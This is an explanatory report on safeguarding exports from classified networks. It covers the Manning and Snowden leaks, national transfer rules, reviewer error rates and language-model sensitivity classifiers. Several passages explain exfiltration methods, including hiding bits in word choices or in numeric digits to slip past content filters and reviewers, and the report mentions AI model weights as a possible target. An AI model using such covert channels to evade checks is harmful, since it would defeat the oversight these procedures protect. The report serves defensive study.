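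A reviewer who looked for secrets in either file would find none. The ministry could break the link between the files by reporting the flights only by quarter, but somebody would first have to notice the link. A log of earlier exports would help them notice it, but would not include what the smuggler already knows from other sources, such as a port worker who remembers the visitors.

Intelligence analysts do this kind of work every day. According to *United States v. Manning*, the 2018 judgment on her appeal, Manning's job included plotting individual battlefield reports on maps to reveal patterns, and she knew that the enemy studied American operations in a similar way. Whether people could be identified from the Welsh health data also depended on what its readers knew. The data gave initials, date of birth, sex and area, and its designers expected that only readers with other detailed case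 information could identify anyone. But an employer or neighbour might know enough to recognise someone.

Collecting records in one place also increases the damage from a single mistake. Auditors once asked Britain's tax authority for a sample of its child benefit data. Staff copied all the records, covering 7.5 million claimants, onto two discs and sent them by untracked post, but the discs never arrived.

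### Manning

Manning went to Iraq as an intelligence analyst in October 2009. The job gave her access to SIPRNet, a Secret-level network that works much like a separate internet for the American military. Takai and Ferguson (2011), testifying to the Senate for the Defense Department in *Joint Statement for the Record*, said the network had between 400,000 and 500,000 users in the department. Manning could read battlefield reports from two wars, assessments of detainees at Guantánamo Bay and State Department cables on it.

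Manning carried the data out on CDs. She copied thousands of battlefield reports onto a disc at work, took it to her quarters and transferred the files to her own laptop and then to a memory card. She uploaded them to WikiLeaks in January 2010 while on leave in Maryland. In a later online chat, she described bringing in a rewritable disc labelled as music, erasing the songs and writing compressed data in their place. To collect the cables, she installed Wget, an unauthorised program that downloads large numbers of files automatically. Forensic evidence indicated that she downloaded about 250,000 cables, although one large file was corrupted and she could not send them all.

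Discs attracted no attention because the unit relied on them to share products too large to email and to pass material to Iraqi partners. A content filter would not have stopped the leak, since the discs did not go through one. The leak was discovered after Manning described it online to a hacker, Adrian Lamo, who reported her in May 2010.

Two internal Defense Department studies then found that units in the field relied too heavily on removable media and that the department had little ability to detect unusual behaviour on classified networks. By March 2011 the department had disabled writing to removable media on all but about 12% of SIPRNet machines. The exceptions were under strict controls, such as designated kiosks that required two people. Security software reported each write as it happened. The department was also issuing 500,000 smart cards to link each use of data to a particular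 person. The State Department's cables were removed from SIPRNet, as Serbu reported for Federal News Network. The Federation of American Scientists' *Network Monitoring* (2012) reports that US Cyber Command began monitoring the network for anomalous behaviour.

These measures restricted ways of removing data more than access to it. Takai and Ferguson expected that better controls could keep a financial analyst away from large amounts of intelligence data. But they said a general intelligence analyst, as Manning had been, would still need "enormous amounts of data" to do the job.

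### Snowden

Edward Snowden was a contract systems administrator at the Hawaii site of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency. He maintained computers and moved large numbers of files between servers. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) dates the start of his mass downloads to 12 July 2012. He used Wget and a similar tool, both already on the network for administrators, and sometimes wrote short scripts to list the pages to collect. He also searched colleagues' network drives and persuaded several of them to give him their security credentials. They did not know what he was doing, but one lost a security clearance and resigned.

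The copying triggered no alert for abnormal traffic, because moving data in bulk was part of Snowden's job. A fellow administrator noticed that his drive was unusually full and asked about it, but Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties. He had probably taken about 1.5 million documents by the time he left for Hong Kong in May 2013. The National Cyber Security Centre cites a reported figure of 1.7 million, of which he quickly gave 200,000 to journalists.

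How the documents left the building is less certain, because the public version of the committee's review omits many details. The review treats removable media as the route that the NSA should have closed. The National Cyber Security Centre mentions reports that he smuggled flash drives past guards, and a rival theory that he sent the data over encrypted network connections.

The committee was hostile to Snowden and did not interview him. His lawyer, Ben Wizner, called its report dishonest and said it contained no credible evidence of harm, according to IBTimes UK's *Congressional report finds Edward Snowden did 'tremendous damage' to US*. That dispute is mostly about his motives and the consequences of his actions. The committee's account of his methods is more credible, because it draws on the NSA's own forensic work and reflects badly on the agency.

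In the committee's view, three fairly simple measures would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he took. The NSA could have detected malicious use of tools such as Wget, disabled removable media for staff who did not need them, and required two people for each transfer to such media. Sixteen months before his downloads began, the Defense Department had reported both kinds of restriction on removable media on SIPRNet, but the NSA had not put equivalent controls on the networks he used.

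After the leak, the NSA started 40 security initiatives. In an August 2016 audit, the Department of Defense Inspector General examined seven and found that the NSA had carried out two effectively and two partly, and had failed to carry out three. One of the three was meant to reduce the number of data transfer agents, the people authorised to move data to or from a system on removable media. The NSA did not know how many agents it had, because its manually kept list had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In early 2014 it made everyone reapply, counted the applications and declared the reduction complete, but the number of approved agents then rose for a year. The auditors also saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. The NSA replied that it had acted urgently and that nobody could eliminate insider risk. The auditors agreed with both points but said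 the NSA should still have had a plan for measuring whether its changes worked.

### Data hidden inside valid data

As far as is publicly known, Manning and Snowden did not have to get their files past a filter that inspected content. A thief who could only send data out through such a filter might try to hide it inside a legitimate document. This is possible because a writer can make many choices that affect neither a document's meaning nor its validity, and those choices can carry a message to a recipient who knows the code.

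A sender can hide a secret in the wording of an accurate, correctly marked report. Each free choice between two equivalent wordings can carry one bit, so a report with 100 such choices can carry 100 bits. Five bits are enough to represent any letter of the alphabet, so 100 bits can spell out 20 letters, which is enough for an informant's name. A filter that looks for forbidden content finds nothing, because the secret lies in which wordings the sender chose.

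A cross-domain solution can leave fewer choices for hiding data by converting files to a standard form. If it standardized 90 of the 100 wordings, each report could carry only ten bits, and sending the name would take ten reports. The remaining choices are harder to remove because an author has to decide which facts to include and in what order. A message with a few fixed fields has less room for hidden data than a report, and an image has much more.

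The Australian Cyber Security Centre considers the ways to hide data inside valid data effectively unlimited. It says a cross-domain solution that handles complex data can reduce the bandwidth of covert channels (how much they carry in a given time) but is unlikely to eliminate the risk of exfiltration. It also recommends monitoring the size and number of transfers and acting when they exceed set limits.

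Reducing the bandwidth protects large secrets better than small ones. A ten-kilobyte document contains about 80,000 bits, so smuggling it out at ten bits per report would take 8,000 reports. A database or the weights of a large AI model would take far more, but a short password could still leave in a handful of reports.

A human thief may not need hidden encoding to steal something as small as a name, which can simply be memorised. Insiders also photograph screens, as the National Cyber Security Centre points out, and no export filter can prevent that. Hidden encoding is more useful to malicious software, which can't physically carry data out of the building. Such software may also avoid the export route. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns of channels that use sound, vibration or electromagnetic signals, which carry little data but can be very hard to detect.

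### Cleaning up after a spill

If the ministry discovers that a Secret report has reached its office network, staff have to work out who received it, block access to it, and find every copy, including those in mailboxes and backups. They also have to check whether anyone forwarded it to another network. Ordinary deletion is not enough, because it usually leaves the data on the disk until something overwrites it. Investigators found about 74,000 deleted military email addresses on Manning's laptop. The ministry may therefore have to wipe or destroy some of the drives.

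Taking the data down quickly limits how many people see it, but may still be too late. People accessed the honours list 3,872 times in the two hours and 21 minutes it was online. The Welsh health data had 56 views in 20 hours. Such counts can help the owner estimate the damage, but they don't show who kept a copy or passed it on.

A careless clean-up can make a spill worse. In 2017 Britain's inquiry into child sexual abuse sent an email that showed victims' addresses to the other recipients. It then asked everyone to delete the message, and some people pressed "reply all", which spread the addresses again.

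An organisation can't respond to a leak until it discovers it. The Ministry of Defence learned of the Afghan leak in mid-August 2023, about 18 months after it happened, according to Erdos (2025) in *How Exposed?*. A court then issued a super-injunction, which bans publishing the information and revealing that the order exists. The order could limit further publicity, but it could not recall copies that people already had. The government also set up a scheme to relocate people affected by the leak, since moving them could protect them even if the Taliban had their names.

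After a large theft, just working out what the thief took can be a huge task. The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million documents that Snowden had removed. The intelligence agencies assessed only a small subset, and the House Intelligence Committee was concerned that they had no plans to examine most of the rest. The committee estimated that the government had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars limiting the damage and would eventually spend billions.

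## Who may release data from a more sensitive network, and by what procedure?

Manning picked the files, copied them onto a disc and carried it out of the building without anyone's approval. Organisations that export data from secret networks try to prevent this by splitting the job between several people. This also helps catch honest mistakes, since the person who wrote a file has trouble seeing what is wrong with it.

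### Four roles

A requester has a reason to want a file on the less sensitive network. A data transfer agent, a trained and named person, makes the copy. A reviewer who knows the subject reads the file and judges whether it contains anything secret. The release authority is the person or service authorized to approve the export.

The requester knows why the file matters but may be in a hurry to send it. A transfer agent may know every place where data can be hidden in a spreadsheet and still not recognise an informant's name. The reviewer would recognise the name but doesn't need to write to a disc, and withholding that access stops the reviewer from copying data to a disc and carrying it out. A release authority with no stake in the deadline finds it easier to refuse a release.

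A thief who holds only one of these roles has to recruit or deceive somebody else. Snowden deceived colleagues into giving him their credentials, so a computer that identifies users only by their accounts could have counted him as two people. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees American companies with classified contracts, uses two safeguards, which its *NISP Authorization Office (NAO)* describes. Under dual authorisation, only a data transfer agent may copy data from a classified system to removable media, and only the company's security manager for the system, or a representative, may switch on the permission to do so. Under two-person integrity, two authorised people have to be in the room throughout the transfer, so borrowed passwords would not be enough. DCSA requires two-person integrity only for exports.

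Becoming an agent requires three signatures on DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form*. A manager makes the request and promises to order transfers to an unclassified environment "only when absolutely necessary". The agent accepts responsibility, and a security officer certifies that the agent knows the procedures and the relevant classification guides, which list the facts that are secret. Guidance from DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service (DSS, 2018), counts agents as privileged users even if they only bring data in. DCSA wants companies to appoint as few agents as possible. Someone also has to keep track of how many there are, because a list of agents can be lost, as the NSA's was.

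The fourth role is the hardest to identify in the American procedure because much of the approval happens in advance. A DCSA authorising official approves the procedure, the file formats and any automated tools. The information owner, a government official with authority over the data, sets the rules for protecting it and can add requirements. Once these approvals and rules are in place, the agent and the reviewer can release an ordinary file without going back to DCSA. Australia and New Zealand instead require a trusted person or service to approve what leaves their more highly classified systems.

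### Which American rules are in force

DCSA calls an export an assured file transfer. The older name was trusted download (DSS 2019, list of changed terms). The rules have also changed several times, and old versions still circulate.

Contractors must now follow the DCSA Assessment and Authorization Guide (DAAG), according to *NISP Cybersecurity Office (NCSO)* by DCSA, which is responsible for about 6,000 classified systems. Neto still directs security managers to version 2.2 of the earlier manual in *Best Practices for Obtaining & Maintaining an Authorized Information System*.

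DCSA distributes the guide through a government system called eMASS and sends copies on request, but does not post it on its website. The example below follows version 2.1 of the earlier manual, DCSA's *Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency Assessment and Authorization Process Manual* (2020), which is public and describes the steps in detail. A contractor making a transfer today would have to check each step against the guide.

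### One text file, from request to log entry

Suppose a company makes shaft bearings for a warship and keeps the results of sea trials on a Secret system. An engineer wants to send some vibration measurements to a lubricant supplier whose staff have no clearances. She requests the transfer and explains that the supplier needs the measurements to diagnose a fault. She has to give a reason because the export log must include a documented mission justification.

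Her measurements are in a spreadsheet, which can't leave in that form. DCSA authorises five formats: plain text, HTML (the format of web pages), and images in JPEG, BMP or GIF. Spreadsheets and databases must be converted to plain text, which removes hidden tabs like those that exposed the Northern Irish police and the Afghan applicants. The agent exports the sheet as a text file of 600 lines, scans the media for viruses and puts the file in a new, empty folder so that nothing else is copied by accident. He also checks the file and folder names, because a folder named after a classified project could disclose a secret even if the table inside were harmless.

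The reviewer then opens the file in Notepad, a simple text editor, and reads all of it. DCSA's instruction is to "Review all the files and not just random samples". On line 412 she finds a technician's remark, "worst at full speed, 34 knots". The ship's classification guide lists its top speed as Secret, so she deletes the remark, which a keyword filter for the word SECRET would have missed.

If the file is too big for Notepad, the reviewer can use Microsoft Word, but only after turning on the display of hidden text and tracked changes and checking comments, footnotes and file properties. She then saves the file as plain text again to remove anything Word added. The instructions for Unix computers suggest a hex editor, which displays every byte of a file. Anything the reviewer can't make sense of counts as classified at the level of the whole system. So do binary databases, compressed archives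 and compiled programs, because nobody can generally judge their sensitivity without intensive technical analysis. A company that wants to export a program normally reviews its source code, sends that as text and compiles it again on the other side.

For slides and drawings, review comes before conversion instead of after. A slide may have text behind a picture, and saving the slide as an image merges the layers, so nobody can remove the text separately afterwards. The reviewer therefore opens the file in the program that made it, ungroups everything on the slide, steps through the objects one at a time, and moves or recolours any she can't see.

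The engineer has also asked for a drawing of the propeller to go on the same disc. Neither the drawing nor the edited text file contains anything secret by itself, but anyone with both can estimate the speed that the reviewer has just deleted. The drawing gives the propeller's pitch, the distance it would advance in one turn through a solid, as 5.5 metres. The measurements in the text file show the shaft turning 200 times a minute at full power. Multiplying the two gives 1,100 metres a minute, or about 36 knots. The real speed is slightly lower because a propeller slips in water.

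DCSA requires a check for this kind of aggregation across all the files on the disc, so the drawing stays behind. The check as written covers only that disc. If the drawing had gone to the supplier a month earlier, somebody would have to remember that transfer or look it up in the log.

The agent now copies the text file to a factory-fresh disc, because a used disc could hold remains of earlier files. On some systems, even a new disc could receive classified data along with the file. Computers store files in blocks of a fixed size, and the last block is seldom full. On a system with blocks of 32,768 bytes, a file of 40,000 bytes takes up two blocks and leaves 25,536 bytes unused. DSS's *Trusted Download*, an older version of the rules, warned that Windows 95 and some other systems could fill this space with random pieces of the computer's memory, including classified ones. Comparing the copy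 with the original would not have revealed them, because they were not part of the file. DSS therefore required special copying software for those systems.

As soon as the copy is complete, the agent write-protects the disc, lists its contents to make sure that it holds only the intended file, and compares the copy with the original. If the disc holds anything else, it counts as classified and he cannot use it for another such transfer. Otherwise he labels it UNCLASSIFIED. Without this procedure he would have to label it Secret whatever it held, because media from a classified system take the level of the most sensitive data on that system.

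Finally, the agent logs the date, the engineer's name and her justification, the file's name, format and classification, the systems it came from and went to, and the number of copies. He adds his own name and the second person's, who has been there throughout and verified the transfer.

Most of these steps guard against accidents. They would do less to stop an engineer who wanted to smuggle something out. She could encode it in the last digits of the 600 readings, much as a sender can encode a name in a report's wording, and the numbers would still look plausible to the reviewer. Each last digit can carry about 3.3 bits, so the file could hide nearly 2,000 bits, or about 400 letters.

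### Sampling and accepted risk

Reading everything takes a long time, and the older American rules allowed some shortcuts. DSS accepted a review of at least 20% of a large printed document. The government's manual for contractors at the time also let them check the markings on large volumes of output by random or representative sampling, if the agency had approved the method. DSS's procedure for electronic files already prohibited random sampling, and the 2020 manual does too.

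Reviewing a 20% sample can show that a whole batch has the wrong markings, but it will probably miss a single stray paragraph. Suppose a 500-page printout contains one secret sentence, and a reviewer who never misses anything reads 100 pages chosen at random. She has a one in five chance of reading the page with the secret. If secrets appear on five separate pages, her chance of finding at least one rises to about 67%, since the chance of missing all five is roughly 0.8⁵, or 33%.

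DSS nevertheless considered printing the only "SAFE" way to take unclassified information off a classified system. Paper has no hidden tabs or leftover memory, and once the pages had been reviewed, somebody could scan them into the other computer. The 2020 manual still states that printing eliminates the vulnerabilities of electronic media, and it doesn't count a reviewed printout as an assured file transfer. It calls for a comprehensive review by an expert but gives no percentage.

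A contractor may need to export a format outside the list of five, such as a design file that would be useless as text. Under the older rules, the government customer or owner of the data had to acknowledge and accept the extra risk in writing. The contractor could not accept it alone, which is reasonable because a leak would harm the government more than the contractor. Under the 2020 version, the contractor describes the format or procedure in its security plan, and DCSA's authorising official must approve it after a "rigorous review". An information owner may impose further conditions.

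Such an acceptance shows that somebody with authority over the secret knew what the procedure could miss and decided that the export was worth the risk, but it doesn't make the file any safer. DCSA also considers automated review tools better practice than a manual checklist, although the authorising official must approve the tool first.

### Australia's signature and New Zealand's exceptions

Australia's rules of June 2026 focus more on who approves a release than on how to inspect a file. Before data leaves a SECRET or TOP SECRET system, the Australian Signals Directorate requires a trustworthy source to review and authorise it, then sign it digitally. The chief information security officer may fill this role or delegate it, and must verify and authorise everyone who fills it. The rule refers to "people and services", which seems to allow software to approve some exports.

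Any later change to the file invalidates the signature, so the approval covers only the exact version that was signed. When staff export a file by hand from a SECRET or TOP SECRET system, they have to validate the signature, search all the text for keywords and look for protective markings that don't suit the destination. The keyword search may catch something the trustworthy source overlooked.

The American contractor gets a similar assurance by comparing the copy with the original in front of a second person. This works at the time, but an investigator a year later would have only a log entry to check. With a signature, the investigator could still check the file itself, if the organisation had kept it. However, a signature proves only who approved the file, and it also covers any hidden tab the signer missed.

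Staff also have to verify the transfer logs for SECRET and TOP SECRET systems in full at least once a month. For less sensitive systems, a partial check is enough, and the rules don't require prior authorisation or a signature. A monthly check may not find a theft until several weeks after it happened. By then it is too late to get the data back, but the check might still help prevent another theft.

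Under the Australian rules, human review comes first for exports but not for imports. A trustworthy source decides whether to export data from a SECRET or TOP SECRET system, and automated checks at the boundary then test what that source approved. Software scans imported data first, and the rules require a reviewer only if the data fails the scan and is quarantined.

New Zealand requires a trusted source to approve every export from Confidential upwards, but it eases the checks for what the GCSB calls highly formatted textual data. This is text with no free-text fields, in which every field has a fixed set of permitted formats and values. A ship's position report might qualify if it contained only a vessel number from a list, a time and two coordinates, but a box for remarks would disqualify it.

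Fixed-format messages and other data both need checks of markings, format, size and keywords, and a search for unexpected attachments. The only extra requirement for other data is a limit on the types that may leave. The larger difference is at gateways, where software can often determine the classification of a fixed-format message by itself. For other data, the GCSB says a human trusted source should assess the classification whenever software can't determine it. Agencies should also audit the complete transfer logs for this other data every month. If they don't, they must audit random parts of the logs every week at random times, which makes it harder for an insider to plan around the audits.

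Nationality, as well as classification, limits where data may go. Some New Zealand information is marked NZEO, for New Zealand Eyes Only, and an ally's network may not receive it however secure it is. Agencies must search all text, at every level of classification, for such material and quarantine whatever they find. Only a trusted source other than the originator may then release it, because a report's author may mistakenly believe that a paragraph is harmless. Australia likewise requires procedures to keep its nationally restricted data off unsuitable foreign systems. Some of that data is releasable only to named countries, so an export that is allowed to one ally may be a data spill if sent to another.

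The table compares the main requirements. The American entries cover manual transfers under the 2020 manual, the Australian entries cover manual transfers on SECRET and TOP SECRET systems, and the New Zealand entries cover systems at Confidential or above.

| Country | Import | Export |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Trained agent, two malware scans, test of write protection, log | Trained agent and a second person present, approved format, new media, full review, aggregation check, label, log with justification |
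| Australia | Malware scan, quarantine on failure, log | Prior review and authorisation, digital signature, signature, marking and keyword checks, quarantine on failure, log |
| New Zealand | Malware scan, format check, search for embedded objects, monitoring, log | Approval by a trusted source, checks of markings, format, size and keywords, search for embedded objects, monitoring, log |

All three countries set stricter requirements for data leaving a more sensitive network than for data entering it. The United States is unusual in requiring a trained agent for imports too, but for imports the agent scans and records the data, and no subject expert has to read it.

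### Human review inside a cross-domain solution

In a manual transfer, the reviewer and the agent can sit next to each other, but when data leaves through a cross-domain solution, the reviewer may be in another building and see only what the system displays. For human review to count as reliable, American technical requirements therefore say that the system must show an authorised person the full content in its native form and wait for that person's response before transferring anything.

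Native form means that the reviewer sees a slide as a slide and a map as a map. If the system displayed only the text extracted from a presentation, the reviewer would not see a photograph of a secret aircraft in it. If it displayed only a summary, the reviewer would be leaving the judgement to whatever produced it. Even when the system displays a file correctly, a reviewer who only glances at a slide could miss text behind a picture.

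The second condition rules out sending a file before checking it, or treating a reviewer's silence as approval. If the reviewer has gone home, the file has to wait, even if somebody in the field needs it that night. Reviewing forty files a day at 15 minutes each would take one person ten hours. An organisation that wants faster exports has to employ more reviewers or send them fewer files.

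## How reliable is human review before release?

A reviewer with access to a whole file may still miss a secret in it. She has to judge whether visible content, such as a remark that a ship reached 34 knots, is sensitive. She also has to notice hidden content, such as the spreadsheet tab that exposed the Afghan applicants. Knowledge of the subject helps her judge what she sees, but even an expert can still miss sensitive data in a tab she never opens.

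The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and that they may do worse as data gets longer or arrives more often, but it gives no figures. Psychologists have measured a similar task, searching for rare targets, in simulated baggage checks and in cancer screening. Their results suggest how export reviewers might fail, but not how often. None of the experiments tested people who review exports from secret networks, and a document differs from an X-ray because the reviewer has to understand it as well as look at it.

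### People miss rare things

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for targets in simulated baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found the same effect in searches for letters, road hazards and skin lesions.

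Specialists make the same mistake at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 test mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed at work, so those seven were not too faint to see. The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a test, but they would probably have tried harder with what they took to be real patients.

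Secrets may be rarer in exports than cancers are in mammograms. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of searches by players of a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players were not professional screeners. The rates apply to single kinds of item, but a ministry has many kinds of secret, and a reviewer may go years without seeing a particular kind in an outgoing file.

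*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people who rarely see a target want more evidence before they report one. It found no consistent change in their ability to tell targets from harmless material, and no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The average size of the shift is uncertain because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when researchers don't publish unremarkable results.

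The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirmed that an image contained no target, which probably taught them to expect none. In two other experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them more willing to report a target. Export reviewers probably get the opposite feedback. A requester will complain if reviewers hold up a harmless file, but often nobody notices when they release a secret. This could make reviewers more willing to approve files.

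Not every study finds more misses when targets are rare. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no such rise for rare lesions, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Some misses may also be slips of the hand. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people can get so used to answering "absent" that they do so too quickly. A reviewer who approves almost every file could develop the same habit, so holding each approved file for a minute might help by giving her time to cancel the approval.

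People also get worse at a task when they have to keep doing it for a long time, even if they aren't tired, as Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024) note in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*. However, early experiments on this decline used signals that soon disappeared, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. A file stays on the screen until the reviewer has finished with it, so a moment's inattention matters less, although she may still start to skim.

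### Trained reviewers disagree

American officials who answer freedom of information requests have to decide which passages to withhold. *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (2020) explains that they have some discretion and that the right decision may depend on facts outside the document. Expert reviewers therefore apply the same exemption differently.

*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) measured disagreement in a related task, picking out documents relevant to a legal case. The first-level reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that a subject expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those the reviewers considered relevant. They agreed on only about a third of the documents that either picked. Earlier studies found overlaps of 16% to 35% between professional reviewers. Even when experts judged the same documents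 twice, their two sets of choices overlapped by only 60% to 81%.

Reviewers may find it easier to agree on whether information is secret than on whether it is relevant, especially when a classification guide lists the exact fact, such as a ship's top speed, as Secret. But no guide can list every combination of individually harmless facts that would reveal that speed. When experts disagree, a reviewer's accuracy is also hard to measure, because nobody can be sure which expert is wrong.

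Rarity may have the opposite effect on these judgements to the one it has on searches. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items that varied gradually from one category to another. When one category became rare and people got no feedback, they began to put borderline items into it. A reviewer who rarely sees a real secret might likewise start to hold back harmless paragraphs, while still failing to look for hidden tabs.

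### Ten secrets in 10,000 exports

Suppose the ministry exports 10,000 files a year, about 40 each working day, and ten of the year's files contain a secret. One reviewer checks them all. She misses 30% of the secrets, the same rate as in the baggage and mammogram experiments, and wrongly stops 2% of the harmless files, a rate chosen for illustration.

| File | Stopped | Released | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
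| Contains a secret | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Harmless | 200 | 9,790 | 9,990 |
| Total | 207 | 9,793 | 10,000 |

Only about one in 30 of the files the reviewer stops contains a secret, so her colleagues may come to see her as a nuisance. She makes the right decision on 98% of the files, but someone who approved everything unread would be right 99.9% of the time and would release all ten secrets. The ministry therefore can't judge a reviewer by the share of correct decisions, and has to count missed secrets and false alarms separately.

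The result also depends heavily on the assumed error rates. If she missed 73% of the secrets, as the game's players did with the rarest items, about seven would get out. If she wrongly stopped 20% of the harmless files, which was the radiologists' false-alarm rate at work in the study by Evans and colleagues, she would hold up about eight a day.

A second reviewer could help a lot if either reviewer could stop a file and the two made their mistakes independently. The chance that both missed a given secret would be 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, so on average 0.9 secrets would get out instead of three. The number of harmless files stopped would rise from 200 to about 396. If both reviewers always missed the same secrets, three would still get out.

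In letter searches that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2024, volunteers looked for a T among Ls and saw each display twice. In displays of 18 letters, they missed 41% of the targets the first time, 36% the second time and 20% both times. The last figure would have been 15% if the errors were independent, and 36% if every target missed the second time had also been missed the first. Most misses were therefore chance lapses, although an earlier experiment found more repeated misses when targets were faint.

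The 20% is about a quarter of the way from independent to fully shared errors. If the ministry's reviewers shared their errors to the same degree, about 1.4 secrets would get out. But the volunteers were checking their own work. Two different people may share fewer errors, or more if they had the same training.

Experiments on adding a second searcher have had mixed results. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which it reduced the tendency to miss rare targets and one in which it didn't. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the two people in the unsuccessful study worked together. People who work side by side can influence each other, so a ministry that wants independent errors should have its reviewers read separately and not see each other's verdicts. The American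 rules require a second person during an export, but this doesn't guarantee an independent review, because that person might only watch the transfer.

### Software as a second reader

Software could do the second reading at much lower cost. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) tested language models on 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House documents. The models had to find sentences that revealed internal deliberations, which American law lets agencies withhold. This task differs from finding military secrets, but both require judging what a sentence means.

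One of the models, Qwen3.5 9B, can run on a single graphics card, so an organisation could use it inside an isolated network. Given step-by-step instructions and some difficult examples, it found 80% of the 1,291 deliberative sentences and missed about 258. Only 54% of the sentences it flagged were deliberative. It wrongly flagged about 870 sentences, or 27% of the non-deliberative ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well without examples. Both are relatively cheap models, so the results don't show what the strongest models can do.

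If software had the same error rates on the ministry's exports, it would flag eight of the ten secrets along with about 2,700 harmless files. Only 0.3% of its flags would be correct, compared with 54% in the test. The share is lower because only 0.1% of the exports contain a secret, whereas 29% of the test sentences were deliberative.

*A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) describes a classifier for operators of critical infrastructure that detected 93.54% of sensitive documents. The classifier combines several models, partly because many classifiers can read only a limited amount of text and may miss evidence deep in a long document. The detection rate can't be judged without the false-alarm rate, since a system that flagged every document would detect 100% of the sensitive ones.

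A classifier can also score well by learning to recognise the classification codes or distribution notices that many sensitive documents contain, instead of the sensitive content. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) warns that such a model does very well in tests but fails on documents without the markings. The paper therefore removes the markings from its test collection, which comes from diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks. On a secret network, a model that relied on markings would miss the same files as a simple keyword filter.

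The benefit of a good classifier also depends on how the reviewer uses it. Reviewers can accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Suppose the software misses 20% of secrets and the reviewer independently misses 30%. If she reads every file and either she or the software can stop it, only 6% of the secrets get out. If she reads only the flagged files, she never sees the 20% that the software missed, and she overlooks 30% of the remaining 80%. As a result, 44% get out, compared with 30% if she had read every file without the software. However, the safer arrangement also stops every harmless file that the software flags.

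McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis ran a user study on how a classifier's accuracy and confidence affect reviewers (*How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review*). According to Larooij and Graus, earlier research found that help from a classifier substantially improved reviewers' accuracy and speed. Reviewers could still trust the software too much, doing better overall but worse on the files it wrongly passes. Larooij and Graus also caution that a language model's explanation can be plausible but wrong, which might make a bad verdict more convincing.

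Adding more software checks can make detection worse. Larooij and Graus tried a panel of three Qwen agents, in which the second saw the first one's answer and the third broke any tie. The panel found 40% of deliberative sentences, compared with 46% for a single agent with the same simple instructions. In a majority vote, two mistaken checkers can overrule a correct one. An organisation that mainly fears leaks could instead let any one checker stop a file, though this would cause more false alarms.

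### Ways to catch more secrets

The GCSB considers text in **restricted formats** less likely to contain hidden data or classified content, though it says this only partly reduces the risk. Software that checks these files can also give the reviewer more time for the rest. If software could check 8,000 of the ministry's exports as fixed-format messages, and all ten secrets were in the other 2,000, the reviewer would have five times as long for each file. One in 200 of the files reviewed would contain a secret, instead of one in 1,000. Secrets would still be rare, however, and an intelligence assessment can't be reduced to a few fixed fields.

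**Displaying hidden content** lets reviewers judge material they would otherwise have to search for. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wants manual review to reveal any hidden content to a knowledgeable reviewer. Suppose four of the ministry's ten secrets are in hidden tabs or comments, and each reviewer misses 30% of the secrets displayed. The table gives the average number of secrets that would get out.

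| Reviewers | Ordinary display | Display that reveals hidden content |
|---|---:|---:|
| One | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| Two, with independent errors | 4.5 | 0.9 |

A better display is more useful than a second reviewer for finding hidden data, because the second reviewer can't see the data either. But a display can only reveal the kinds of hiding place its designers know about, and it can't expose a message encoded in the choice between two ordinary words.

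People can also overlook things in plain view. In an eye-tracking experiment by Becker and colleagues, volunteers never looked at about 18% of the targets and looked at another 14% without reporting them. Other researchers showed people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, but this did not reduce misses. Listing each hidden tab or comment and requiring a separate decision on it may therefore work better than displaying everything and hoping the reviewer notices.

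**Seeded test files** are harmless files with fake secrets that managers slip into the reviewer's workload. Airports similarly project images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. In the eye-tracking experiment, such tests raised the share of real targets that volunteers found from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another experiment, which had two kinds of target but used only one in the tests, volunteers got no better at finding the other kind. If a ministry always planted fake names of informants, its reviewers might therefore get no better at spotting other secrets, such as a ship's speed.

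The volunteers saw one test for every three real searches. At that rate, the ministry would need more than 3,000 test files a year, which its reviewers would have to read on top of the real exports. A few tests a month would probably not make secrets seem common enough to change how reviewers search. The radiologists still missed 30% of the cancers even though the test cases roughly tripled the share of patients with cancer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that inserting test cases did not lead to more cancers being detected than having two people screen each case.

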